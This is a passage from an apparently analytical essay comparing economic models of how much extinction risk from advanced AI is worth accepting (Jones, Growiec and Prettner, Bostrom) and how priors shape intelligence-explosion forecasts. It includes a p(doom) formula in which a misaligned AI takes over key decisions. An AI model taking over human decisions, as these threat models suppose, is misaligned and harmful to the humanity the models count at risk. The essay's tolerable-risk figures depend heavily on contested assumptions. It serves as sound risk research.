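u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log(c) when γ = 1

With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society stops when v reaches 10. At γ = 1, this takes 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and society accepts a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption grows by 57%, and the accepted risk is 4%. If δ is 2%, the threshold g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so society should never use the AI. The discount rate makes no difference here because it scales gains and losses equally.

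The second model spreads growth over time and makes the choice all or nothing. Adopting AI carries a single immediate risk of extinction, and the cut-off is the highest risk worth taking:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the cut-offs when AI raises growth to 10%, when it delivers infinite consumption at once, and when it also halves the death rate.

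| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little in the lower rows because utility is bounded when γ is above 1. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ at 2, the function becomes u = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, reaching 7 would justify an extinction risk of at most 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth also moves utility towards 7, though more slowly, and allowing for that halves the cut-off to 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

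This bound doesn't limit the gains from longer lives. In the table, halving the death rate raises the cut-off to at least a quarter, however risk-averse people are. This is because society discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the death rate, so the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% and a constant stream of utility becomes a third more valuable.

Lowering the discount rate can lower or raise the cut-off, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%. At the lower discount rate, the combined rate of discounting and death is 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as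 valuable. This assumes that births continue at the same rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever.

If γ is 2 and AI has no effect on mortality, the expected risk of 8.4% in the worked example is too high at any growth rate, because even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. The slowed version's risk of 5.9% is acceptable if AI raises growth to about 20% a year or more. If AI also halves the death rate, both risks are well below the acceptable limit. The decision therefore depends as much on how AI affects medicine as on the speed of the explosion.

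Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people regard extinction as worse, which would lower the cut-offs. He also leaves out safety research that could reduce the risk before AI is used. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds such research to the first model, along with 2% growth in the years without AI. In the case where that growth matters most, the best period of AI use drops from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that cuts the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. The gain can reach 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the harm from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of the extra safety.

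### Growiec and Prettner on the tolerable probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner begin with the ways in which an AI able to do all economically valuable work could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Such an AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it isn't, then with probability p₄ it cannot correct its goals when circumstances change, which leads to doom later. Setting all four to 50% gives a 19% probability of doom. The paper doesn't claim to know the real values. It calculates how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept.

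The planner maximises the discounted sum of utility, ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt, where

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here θ (theta) is risk aversion, the same quantity as γ, and C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has zero utility. If misalignment means immediate extinction, the highest tolerable p₃ is again 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with safe AI. The table gives the tolerable risk if an AI takeover raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%.

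| θ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, which gives a tolerable risk of 0.28%. Growth makes little difference at that level of risk aversion, since the tolerable risk is 0.11% with 5% growth and 0.30% with 40% growth. They write that a more patient planner would accept more risk, but their results clearly support this only when θ is 1 or less, which means utility has no upper bound. With bounded utility, patience mostly lowers the tolerable risk, as in the version of Jones's model where people don't live longer.

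Jones's cut-offs for infinite consumption were 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3, so a tolerable risk of 0.28% at the lower risk aversion of 1.5 looks surprisingly strict. The difference comes from the assumed value of a year of life. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the zero-utility level. At θ = 1.5, that puts utility at 99.5% of its maximum and makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million at Jones's figure for consumption. Jones's value is six years of consumption. Setting today's consumption at 16 times the zero-utility level matches that value and raises the tolerable risk in the same baseline from 0.28% to about 16%. The tolerable risk can therefore change more than fiftyfold with no change in the growth rate, risk aversion or discount rate. The assumption behind the 0.28% figure is hard to defend, since it values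 a year of life far more highly than people's own choices about risk suggest.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. In their baseline, a planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With θ at 1, the minimum delay is 42 years. If the annual risk of extinction instead rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner would essentially never accept the AI at θ = 1.5.

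The risk curve in that last version is unusual because the danger depends on the level of consumption reached, not on the speed of growth. If the danger ended at some level of consumption, faster growth would be safer because humanity would reach that level sooner, and doubling the growth rate would halve the accumulated hazard. In the model, however, the danger never ends, so faster growth only brings the worst of it sooner. Whether speed helps or harms in such a model depends on whether there is a safe state to reach.

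With θ at 1, ρ at 3% and growth at 30%, the planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the figure is still 25%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion is more robust than the 0.28% figure, because actual spending is close to zero as a share of world output and even a much smaller willingness to pay would exceed it. It assumes that spending can achieve the reduction in risk.

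### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes what he calls a person-affecting stance and asks what would maximise the length and quality of existing people's lives. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will eventually die without some radical advance in medicine.

The simplest comparison is between remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L₀, and with a successful one, L₁. If p is the risk that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

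(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁

The break-even risk in the paper's simplest model is as high as 97%, which means that success would make people's remaining lives about 33 times as long. Somebody with 40 years left would gain more than a thousand. The model ignores how the years are distributed and whether the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. In further models, Bostrom adds safety progress, discounting, better quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years, and still finds that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving priority to the worst off favours even earlier dates.

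Even if a high risk is acceptable, waiting may be better than launching at once, because it may lower the risk. Suppose a fraction m of people die each year and another year of safety work lowers the risk p by d. Ignoring discounting, waiting is better for the people now alive when d is greater than about m × (1 − p). If 1% of people die each year and p is 50%, the risk has to fall by at least half a percentage point a year. McAleese's guess of one point would justify waiting, but a fall of 0.4 points would not, even though launching would carry a 50% chance that everybody dies.

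Someone who wants to minimise the risk of extinction would wait in both cases. For that person, the only downside of a year's delay is the chance of extinction from other causes, which is less than 0.1 percentage points by Ord's figures. Ordinary deaths don't count. The introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions this impersonal perspective and leaves it for later work. The choice of perspective matters here because the two disagree whenever the risk falls by an amount between the two thresholds.

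According to the abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026), the best strategy for many parameter settings is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. One reason to pause late is that safety work may achieve more then. McAleese expects alignment research to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. A yearly figure for speed would not show whether there was a pause, since ten years of progress in one year could include a three-month pause before the most dangerous step or none at all.

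Critics object to using the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a guide to action. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances. One reader, in the discussion of the paper, predicted that people would cite it as support for acceleration although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply to that reader was that the person-affecting view need not be the right one overall and could be one of several considerations in a more complex ethical view. This is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but it means that nobody can take a launch date from the model without first deciding how much weight to give the other considerations.

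### Where effort pays most

The distribution of speeds also affects which preparations are worth making. The benefit of a piece of work is

Σ p(s) × (reduction in H at speed s) × V(s)

where V(s) is how good the future would be if humanity came through an explosion at that speed. With the invented risks above and V the same throughout, removing a tenth of the risk saves 0.6 points in the fastest group, 0.2 in the middle group and 0.04 in the slowest. Work on the fastest group is therefore the better choice as long as it removes more than a third as large a share of the risk as the same effort would in the middle group.

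A project may remove a smaller share of the risk in a very fast explosion, because there is little time to hire people, build institutions or learn from early accidents. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their responses in advance, because events would outpace normal policymaking. If a project could remove 2% of the risk in the fastest group, it would lower total risk by 0.12 points. Removing 10% of the risk in the middle group would lower it by 0.2 points, even though most of the risk is in the fastest group.

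Slower scenarios also give other people time to respond, and one more contributor changes less once governments and companies are spending heavily on a visible problem. The best scenario to target may therefore differ between a researcher who can start on emergency plans today and a foundation that needs several years to spend its money well. The choice also depends on V(s). If a fast explosion is likely to leave a small group in control even when everyone survives, preventing a catastrophe in that scenario preserves a less valuable future, which makes work on slower scenarios relatively more valuable.

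The savings from different policies also don't simply add up. In the worked example, safeguards that halve the risk in the fastest group save 3 points, and slowing half of that group saves 2.5. Doing both saves 4 points rather than 5.5, because slowing leaves fewer fast explosions for the safeguards to make safer.

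## How the shape and range of the prior change the answer

The 8.4% expected risk in the worked example came from a single forecast of speeds. Another defensible prior would have given a different total, so anyone relying on such a figure needs to know which choices it depends on. An analyst chooses at least four things: the shape of the distribution, the data behind it, how far it extends, and the equation that turns inputs into growth.

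The chance that r exceeds 1, written P(r > 1), is a convenient measure for comparing these choices. To translate it into harm, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 1% if progress fades and 10% if it accelerates (both figures are invented). The expected risk is then 1% + 9% × P(r > 1), so each ten-point increase in P(r > 1) adds 0.9 percentage points of risk. Unless credited to a source, the percentages below are new calculations from published figures.

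### Four shapes for one interval

Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.727 to 2.094. Each distribution in the table has 5% of its probability below that interval and 5% above it.

| Shape | Chance that r is between 0.727 and 1 | Chance that r is above 1 | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 27% | 68% | 7.1% |
| Log-normal | 21% | 74% | 7.7% |
| Uniform | 18% | 77% | 7.9% |
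| Normal | 11% | 84% | 8.5% |

The four shapes differ on the yardstick only because they put different amounts of the middle 90% below 1. On an ordinary scale, 1 is 20% of the way from 0.727 to 2.094, so the uniform distribution puts 0.20 × 90%, or 18%, between the lower end and 1. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is 30% of the way, so the log-uniform distribution puts 27% there. For the two bell curves, the answer depends on how many standard deviations 1 is below the median. For the log-normal curve, the distance is 0.210/0.322, or 0.65, which puts 74% of the probability above 1. For the normal curve, it is (1.41 − 1)/0.416, or 0.99, which puts 84% above 1.

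The uniform and normal distributions both have a median of 1.41, well above the published median of 1.26. Leaving them out narrows the answers to between 68% and 74%, a difference of 0.6 points in expected risk. Misreading the interval as a 95% interval would have an effect of similar size, raising the log-normal figure from 74% to 78%.

For reinforcement learning, the 90% interval for r is 0.38 to 2.71. A log-normal curve fitted to that interval has a median of 1.01 and gives a 51% chance that r exceeds 1. But the interval alone is compatible with any chance from 5% to 95%, because the middle 90% of the distribution could lie entirely on either side of 1. The published median is at least 1.2, which raises the lower limit to 50%. A curve with a median of 1.2 and the same lower end, wider below the median than above it on a log scale, gives 60%.

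Shape matters more when the range is wide. Between hard limits of 0.4 and 3.6, the range that Forethought uses, replacing a log-uniform distribution with a uniform one raises the chance of acceleration from 58% to 81%. No single shape is cautious in every respect. The normal distribution gives the highest chance of acceleration in the table, but its chance that r exceeds 3 is less than a fortieth of the log-normal distribution's.

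### Different data

Changing the data moves the answer much further than changing the curve.

| Data behind the estimate | Distribution | Chance that r is above 1 | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | log-normal | 97% | 9.7% |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | log-normal | 74% | 7.7% |
| Computer vision with adjustments, Forethought | log-uniform | 58% | 6.2% |
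| Four efficiency measures, Tadepalli | simulated draws | 56% | 6.0% |
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | normal | 13% | 2.2% |

The highest and lowest rows are 84 points apart, compared with 16 points for the four shapes. Changing the curve for chess to a log-normal with the same centre and proportional error barely matters, giving 15% instead of 13%.

It is hard to say which field is the best guide. Language models most resemble the systems that would do the research. The yearly chess ratings are much better evidence, but chess is a much narrower activity.

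Even within one field, the result can depend on how research effort is measured. The 97% for language models comes from using published papers as the measure. Ho and Whitfill describe a second measure, based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on computation grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. Weighting these rates at 0.67 and 0.33, in line with their estimated shares of research spending, gives a combined rate of 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, about half the paper-based estimate of 1.89. If the proportional uncertainty is the same for both measures, the chance that r exceeds 1 falls from 97% to 45%.

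How an analyst averages conflicting measurements can also move r across the threshold of 1. Tadepalli takes the arithmetic mean of four rates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 a year. The geometric mean, with the same weights, is 0.71, because the lowest rate, 0.09, pulls it down much more. Using the geometric mean lowers r from 1.07 to 0.83 and the chance that r exceeds 1 from 56% to about 34%. Tadepalli rejects one kind of logarithmic average because it would weight each source by its precision, and the lowest rate has no published precision. That objection doesn't apply to a geometric mean with fixed weights.

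### Wider ranges

Widening a prior because one is unsure of it can raise or lower the chance that r exceeds 1, depending on which limit changes. Under a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, that chance is 58%. Doubling the upper limit raises it to 68%, halving the lower limit reduces it to 44%, and doing both gives 55%.

Widening a bell curve can make an explosion less likely while raising the chance of a very high r. Doubling the standard deviation of the log-normal curve for computer vision, while keeping its median at 1.23, lowers the chance that r exceeds 1 from 74% to 63% and raises the chance that r exceeds 3 from 0.3% to 8%. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% for r below 1, 10% for r between 1 and 3, and 50% above that, the expected risk rises from 7.8% to 10.0%, even though an explosion is less likely.

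The yardstick doesn't work for the ceiling, because the ceiling doesn't affect whether r exceeds 1 at the start. A suitable replacement is the chance that the ceiling is at least ten orders of magnitude away, because in Forethought's simulation, ten years of AI progress can't happen if the ceiling is any closer.

| Range for the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
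| 6 to 16 | 60% | 48% |
| 6 to 32 | 85% | 69% |

The log-uniform figures are ln(16/10)/ln(16/6) and ln(32/10)/ln(32/6). Doubling the upper limit raises the figure by more than 20 percentage points, nearly twice the effect of changing the prior's shape. The meaning of "uniform" also depends on the scale. A ceiling that is uniform in orders of magnitude is log-uniform in the factor by which software can improve. If that factor were uniform instead, about 90% of the probability would lie in the last order of magnitude, which would be a poor expression of ignorance.

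A distant ceiling also changes how violent the fastest explosions are. In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, and progress accelerates until r reaches 1. Adding up the acceleration over that stretch gives

log₂(peak pace / initial pace) = p × N × (r − 1 − ln r)/r

where r is the starting value, p is the returns to parallel labour and N is the number of doublings to the ceiling. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. With r at 2 and p at 0.3, the pace then peaks at 3.2 times its initial value if the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, 5.4 times for a ceiling at 16 and 30 times for a ceiling at 32. Forethought's simulation instead counts each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress, which it equates with eight doublings of software. That raises the three figures to 17, 59 and about 3,500. Training runs and experiments would probably limit the pace long before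 it reached the last of these. The upper estimates for the separate gains on Forethought's list add up to only 20 orders of magnitude, so 32 is a stress test rather than a rival forecast. But the example shows why a limit that an analyst picks for convenience can control the most dangerous outcomes.

### Inputs that move together

Simulations usually also assume that the inputs are independent. Suppose λ and β are log-normally distributed with medians of 1.40 and 1.01, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two are independent, r = λ/β has a 72% chance of exceeding 1. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 90%. Each exponent's distribution is unchanged, but high values of λ now tend to come with high values of β, so the ratio varies less.

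A positive correlation between λ and β is reasonable because the historical record constrains their ratio better than it constrains either exponent alone. An analyst who draws λ and β independently from separate ranges discards the evidence about their ratio, which is the stronger evidence.

When an outcome requires several conditions, its probability depends on how they are correlated. In Forethought's inputs, r has a 58% chance of starting above 1, and the ceiling has a 60% chance of being at least ten orders of magnitude away. The chance that both hold is 35% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 18% to 58% depending on how they are related. They might well be related, since a field with many discoveries left to make could have both high returns and a distant ceiling.

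Tadepalli draws his six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. Separate sources make the measurement errors independent, but the true rates may still be linked, since one advance in software can make AI both cheaper and more capable. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of his draws and the capability condition in 85%. Given those shares, both would hold in 41% to 56% of draws under any form of dependence. His estimate of 49% is therefore fairly robust to correlation, and it is more sensitive to the efficiency data.

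### The equation as a hidden prior

All the calculations so far assume that the growth equation is right. In the basic model, dA/dt = kA^p, A becomes infinite in a finite time whenever the growth exponent p is above 1. If the initial growth rate would double software every 4.5 months, this takes 17 months when p is 1.39 and 54 years when p is 1.01.

A continuous prior on p gives zero probability to any single value, including p = 1, so it excludes lasting exponential growth. All the probability goes to progress that fades or progress that becomes infinite. Evidence cannot correct this within the model, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability by a measure of how well the evidence fits, so a prior probability of zero stays zero.

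Ord also considers a slightly different equation, in which progress is proportional to A × log(A). If an analyst gives this equation a 30% weight and the power law the other 70%, and keeps the power law's 74% chance of acceleration, the chance of growth faster than exponential rises to 82%, while the chance of reaching infinity in finite time falls to 52%. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity. Choosing an equation by its outcome is a legitimate way to use prior knowledge, but the growth that follows from the equation is then not independent support for Kurzweil's view.

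The power law also lets any number of researchers work in parallel, so, as Ho and Whitfill point out, it implies nearly infinite progress within minutes if the workforce grows enough. They describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

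### Whether research labour can replace computation

The most consequential disagreement about the equation concerns experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of labour L and computation for research K:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on computation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the price of labour relative to computation rises by 1%, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computation to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed amount of one limits how much output can be gained by adding more of the other.

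On fixed hardware, the condition for an explosion depends on the case. The last column uses the log-normal curve for computer vision, and its middle row also puts a weight of two thirds on computation.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 | 74% |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r > 1 | 0.3% |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | close to zero |

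A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In the middle case, the exact weight matters a lot. Ho and Whitfill put computation's share of research spending between 59% and 75%. Over that range, the chance that the condition holds for language models falls from 20% to 1%, compared with 97% before the correction.

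To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research computation to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computation. Computation became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of research costs fell. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computation and labour look like close substitutes.

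The second specification counts experiments instead of raw computation. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be near the size of the largest training runs, so its cost rises as those runs grow. On that assumption, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't shift their spending towards labour. With the same 27 observations, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

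The two results put the chance of acceleration at either 74% or almost zero, and the data don't show which is right. The first specification uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result greatly, which shouldn't have happened if raw computation were the right input. The second has a serious weakness too, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training computation on both sides of the regression, which probably helps to explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

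Giving the two specifications equal weight yields a 37% chance of acceleration and an expected risk of 4.3%. The choice of weights is almost entirely a matter of judgement, and it affects the answer more than any choice of curve for r does.

Complementary inputs might still allow an explosion if better software lets the same hardware run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. In the equation for F, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so the condition is again r > 1 for every value of σ. This argument fails if experiments have to keep pace with frontier training runs, because the same advances make both more powerful and the number of possible experiments stays the same.

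A large temporary burst is also possible when the inputs are complements. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers ρ = −0.2, at which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula gives a limit of 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2, 1,024 at ρ = −0.1 and 4 at ρ = −0.5.

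Suppose progress becomes 32 times as fast and then halves in pace with each doubling of software, as it would with λ and β both equal to 1. Five doublings would take 4.4 months instead of 22.5, after which the pace would be back to today's. Even this much acceleration counts as a failure to explode under the equation, so the invented risk of 1% for fading progress could be much too low for such a case.

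### Curves that end on a fixed date

An equation can fit a long run of data well and still be unsafe to extrapolate. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. On their curve, population is inversely proportional to the time remaining until Friday, 13 November 2026, when it becomes infinite. Scaling a simple version of the curve to the 1960 population of 3 billion gives a population of about 200 billion divided by the number of years remaining.

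| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |

Twenty years after its publication, the curve was still accurate to within about 4%. It then failed because people were having fewer children, which the equation didn't account for. A forecaster in 1960 who was certain of the hyperbola could have put a wide distribution on the date of its asymptote and still missed what happened. This shows that a curve can fit a long period well and still give a badly wrong forecast, even for the next forty years, though it doesn't show that software will behave like population.

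The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that this curve had little support and that quite different curves fitted the same few data points.

On the accelerating curve, the forecast depends only weakly on how capable AI is now, which is the one thing researchers can measure. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A target ten doublings away takes 29 months to reach. If the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, the target would be about twenty doublings away, but reaching it would take only 40 months. With steady exponential growth, the two waits would be 45 and 90 months.

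The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms but defended an accelerating curve. An AI system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, so if such a system is ever built, the horizon has to reach infinity on a finite date. This argument is a good reason to include curves that bend upwards, and it doesn't require software to become infinitely good. But it doesn't support 10% in particular. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 20% it would take less than two years.

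### Reporting how much the prior matters

A reader can judge an expected-value result only by seeing how it responds to other reasonable choices. The following procedure makes that possible:

1. Define the outcome and its conditions, such as acceleration after full automation on fixed hardware.
2. State the main prior completely: its shape, the probability between the end points, any hard limits, the correlations and the growth equation.
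3. Replace one choice at a time with an alternative that somebody seriously defends, and give the new result for each.
4. Change several choices together, especially those that push the result the same way.
5. Work out how far the result would have to move before the recommended decision changed.
6. List the alternatives that nobody has tested.

The fourth step matters because changing inputs one at a time can hide a failure. In Tadepalli's model, capability returns must exceed 1, and they are 3.45 at his best guesses. They fall to about 1.4 with either the lowest value for how quickly longer tasks become rarer or the assumption that research tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Together, the two changes reduce them to 0.54. Sobol indices for single inputs can also miss such combinations.

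For the fifth step, suppose acceleration adds 9 points of risk, as in the example, and a policy would halve that extra risk but add 1 point through its side effects. The policy reduces total risk if 4.5 × P(r > 1) is more than 1, which means P(r > 1) must be above about 22%.

| Choice | Chance of acceleration | Risk removed, before side effects | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prior: computer vision, log-normal | 74% | 3.3 points | yes |
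| Log-uniform shape | 68% | 3.1 points | yes |
| Normal shape | 84% | 3.8 points | yes |
| Language-model data | 97% | 4.4 points | yes |
| Equal weight on Whitfill and Wu's two results | 37% | 1.7 points | yes |
| Computer-chess data | 13% | 0.6 points | no |
| Fixed computation with a two-thirds weight | 0.3% | 0.01 points | no |

None of the four shapes changes the decision, so arguing further about the curve would waste time in this case. The decision does change for someone who regards chess as the best guide to AI research, or who thinks a lack of experiments would limit what unlimited labour could achieve.

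A share of simulated draws, such as Tadepalli's 49%, can be used as a probability in an expected-value calculation only if the analyst is willing to defend every input distribution as a statement of belief. Otherwise, a table of results under different priors is more informative than any single total.

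## Heavy tails and expectations that are infinite

Replacing one prior with another changed the expected risk but always left it finite. Some averages, however, are infinite. This happens when a quantity can be arbitrarily large and its large values don't become rare fast enough, so the sum of each value times its probability grows without limit. Such a distribution has a heavy, or fat, tail. The log-normal prior for r gives the waiting time for an explosion a tail of this kind, even though the prior itself looks harmless.

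### The average wait

With β at 1.01 and software doubling every 4.5 months, the wait until the basic equation reaches infinity, 1/(β(r − 1)g), is 6.43/(r − 1) months for any r above 1. The wait is therefore longer than t months only if r lies between 1 and 1 + 6.43/t. For large t this is a narrow strip, and its probability is roughly its width times the height of the prior's density at r = 1. The log-normal prior that Li and colleagues use has a density of 1.002 there. Dividing by the 74.3% chance that r is above 1 gives

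P(wait > t, given r > 1) ≈ (6.43 × 1.002)/(0.743 × t) = 8.67/t

The mean waiting time is the area under this probability, ∫ P(wait > t) dt. Between any large t and 2t, the area is 8.67 × ln 2, or about 6 months. Each further doubling of t adds another 6 months or so, and t can double without limit, so the mean is infinite.

Li and colleagues prove that the mean wait is infinite for every prior whose density is continuous and above zero at r = 1. Letting discoveries arrive at random doesn't change the constant of 8.67 months. The infinite mean doesn't come from the 26% chance that no explosion occurs, because the calculation includes only cases where an explosion is certain. The median wait in those cases is only 17.3 months.

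The last column below counts any wait beyond the horizon as if it ended there.

| Horizon | Chance of a longer wait | Mean wait, cut off at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% | 25 months |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 31 months |
| 20 years | 3.7% | 37 months |
| 40 years | 1.8% | 43 months |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 71 months |

The mean wait grows so slowly with the horizon that it is still less than six years at a horizon of a thousand years. An analyst could make the mean finite without a horizon by ruling out values of r between 1 and 1.01, since no wait could then exceed 54 years, but no data could justify excluding those values while keeping the values just outside that range.

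An infinite mean wait need not undermine a risk estimate, because the danger comes mainly from short waits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the explosion takes less than two years, 5% if it takes two to ten years and 1% if it takes longer (invented figures). Under the same prior, the probabilities of these waits are 63%, 30% and 7%, so the expected risk is 14.1%. Waits of more than ten years make the mean infinite but contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. Even if catastrophe were certain after such waits, they would contribute only 7.4 points.

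The infinity also disappears if the analyst averages speeds instead of waits. The speed is the reciprocal of the wait, β(r − 1)g, and its mean under this prior is equivalent to a wait of 14 months. Neither average shows how soon preparations have to be ready. Under the prior, there is a 5% chance that the explosion takes less than five and a half months.

Li and colleagues make a similar calculation for a case where r is known to be 1.39 and each improvement doubles software quality. To have a 95% probability of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months to set up has to begin while software quality still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Their illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so in that model it would already be too late.

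### When the averaged quantity has no bound

A risk can't exceed 100%, but the gain from an explosion has no such limit. Suppose the ceiling on software is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away, the range in Forethought's simulation, and give it a log-uniform distribution. The median ceiling is then 9.8 orders of magnitude, so the median gain in software quality is a factor of about 6 × 10⁹. The mean gain is

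∫ 10^N × p(N) dN ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

which is about 45,000 times the median. Ceilings between 15 and 16 orders of magnitude have less than a 7% chance, but they supply 89% of this mean. Raising the top of the range from 16 to 17 doubles the median gain and multiplies the mean by about nine. By comparison, switching from a log-uniform to a uniform distribution raises the mean by only about half. The end point therefore almost determines the answer.

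Replacing the hard limit with a gradual tail can make the expected gain infinite. If each further order of magnitude is half as likely as the one before, it still contributes five times as much to the mean, because the gain is ten times larger. The mean is finite only if the probability falls more than tenfold with each order of magnitude, and nobody knows enough about the ceiling to say whether it does.

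These figures matter only if value rises in proportion to software quality. If value rises with the number of orders of magnitude gained, the mean is 10.2 with the original range and 10.6 with the wider one. In growth models with bounded utility, such as Jones's at high risk aversion, even an infinite gain has limited value. An analyst who bases a decision on a mean gain has to justify both the distribution of the ceiling and the assumption about how value depends on software quality.

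### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument that extreme outcomes can overwhelm an expected-value calculation comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, put a rough 5% chance on eventual warming above 10°C and 1% on warming above 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and asked what such uncertainty does to a comparison of costs and benefits. His dismal theorem has four premises, shown here for the case in which the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve:

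1. **Unknown spread.** The analyst knows the centre of the bell curve but not its standard deviation, s.
2. **Limited data.** The analyst has n observations and starts from a prior for s proportional to 1/s^k. This prior can make large values of s very improbable, but it never rules them out.
3. **A heavy-tailed posterior.** Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution. Far from the centre, its density falls only as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k.
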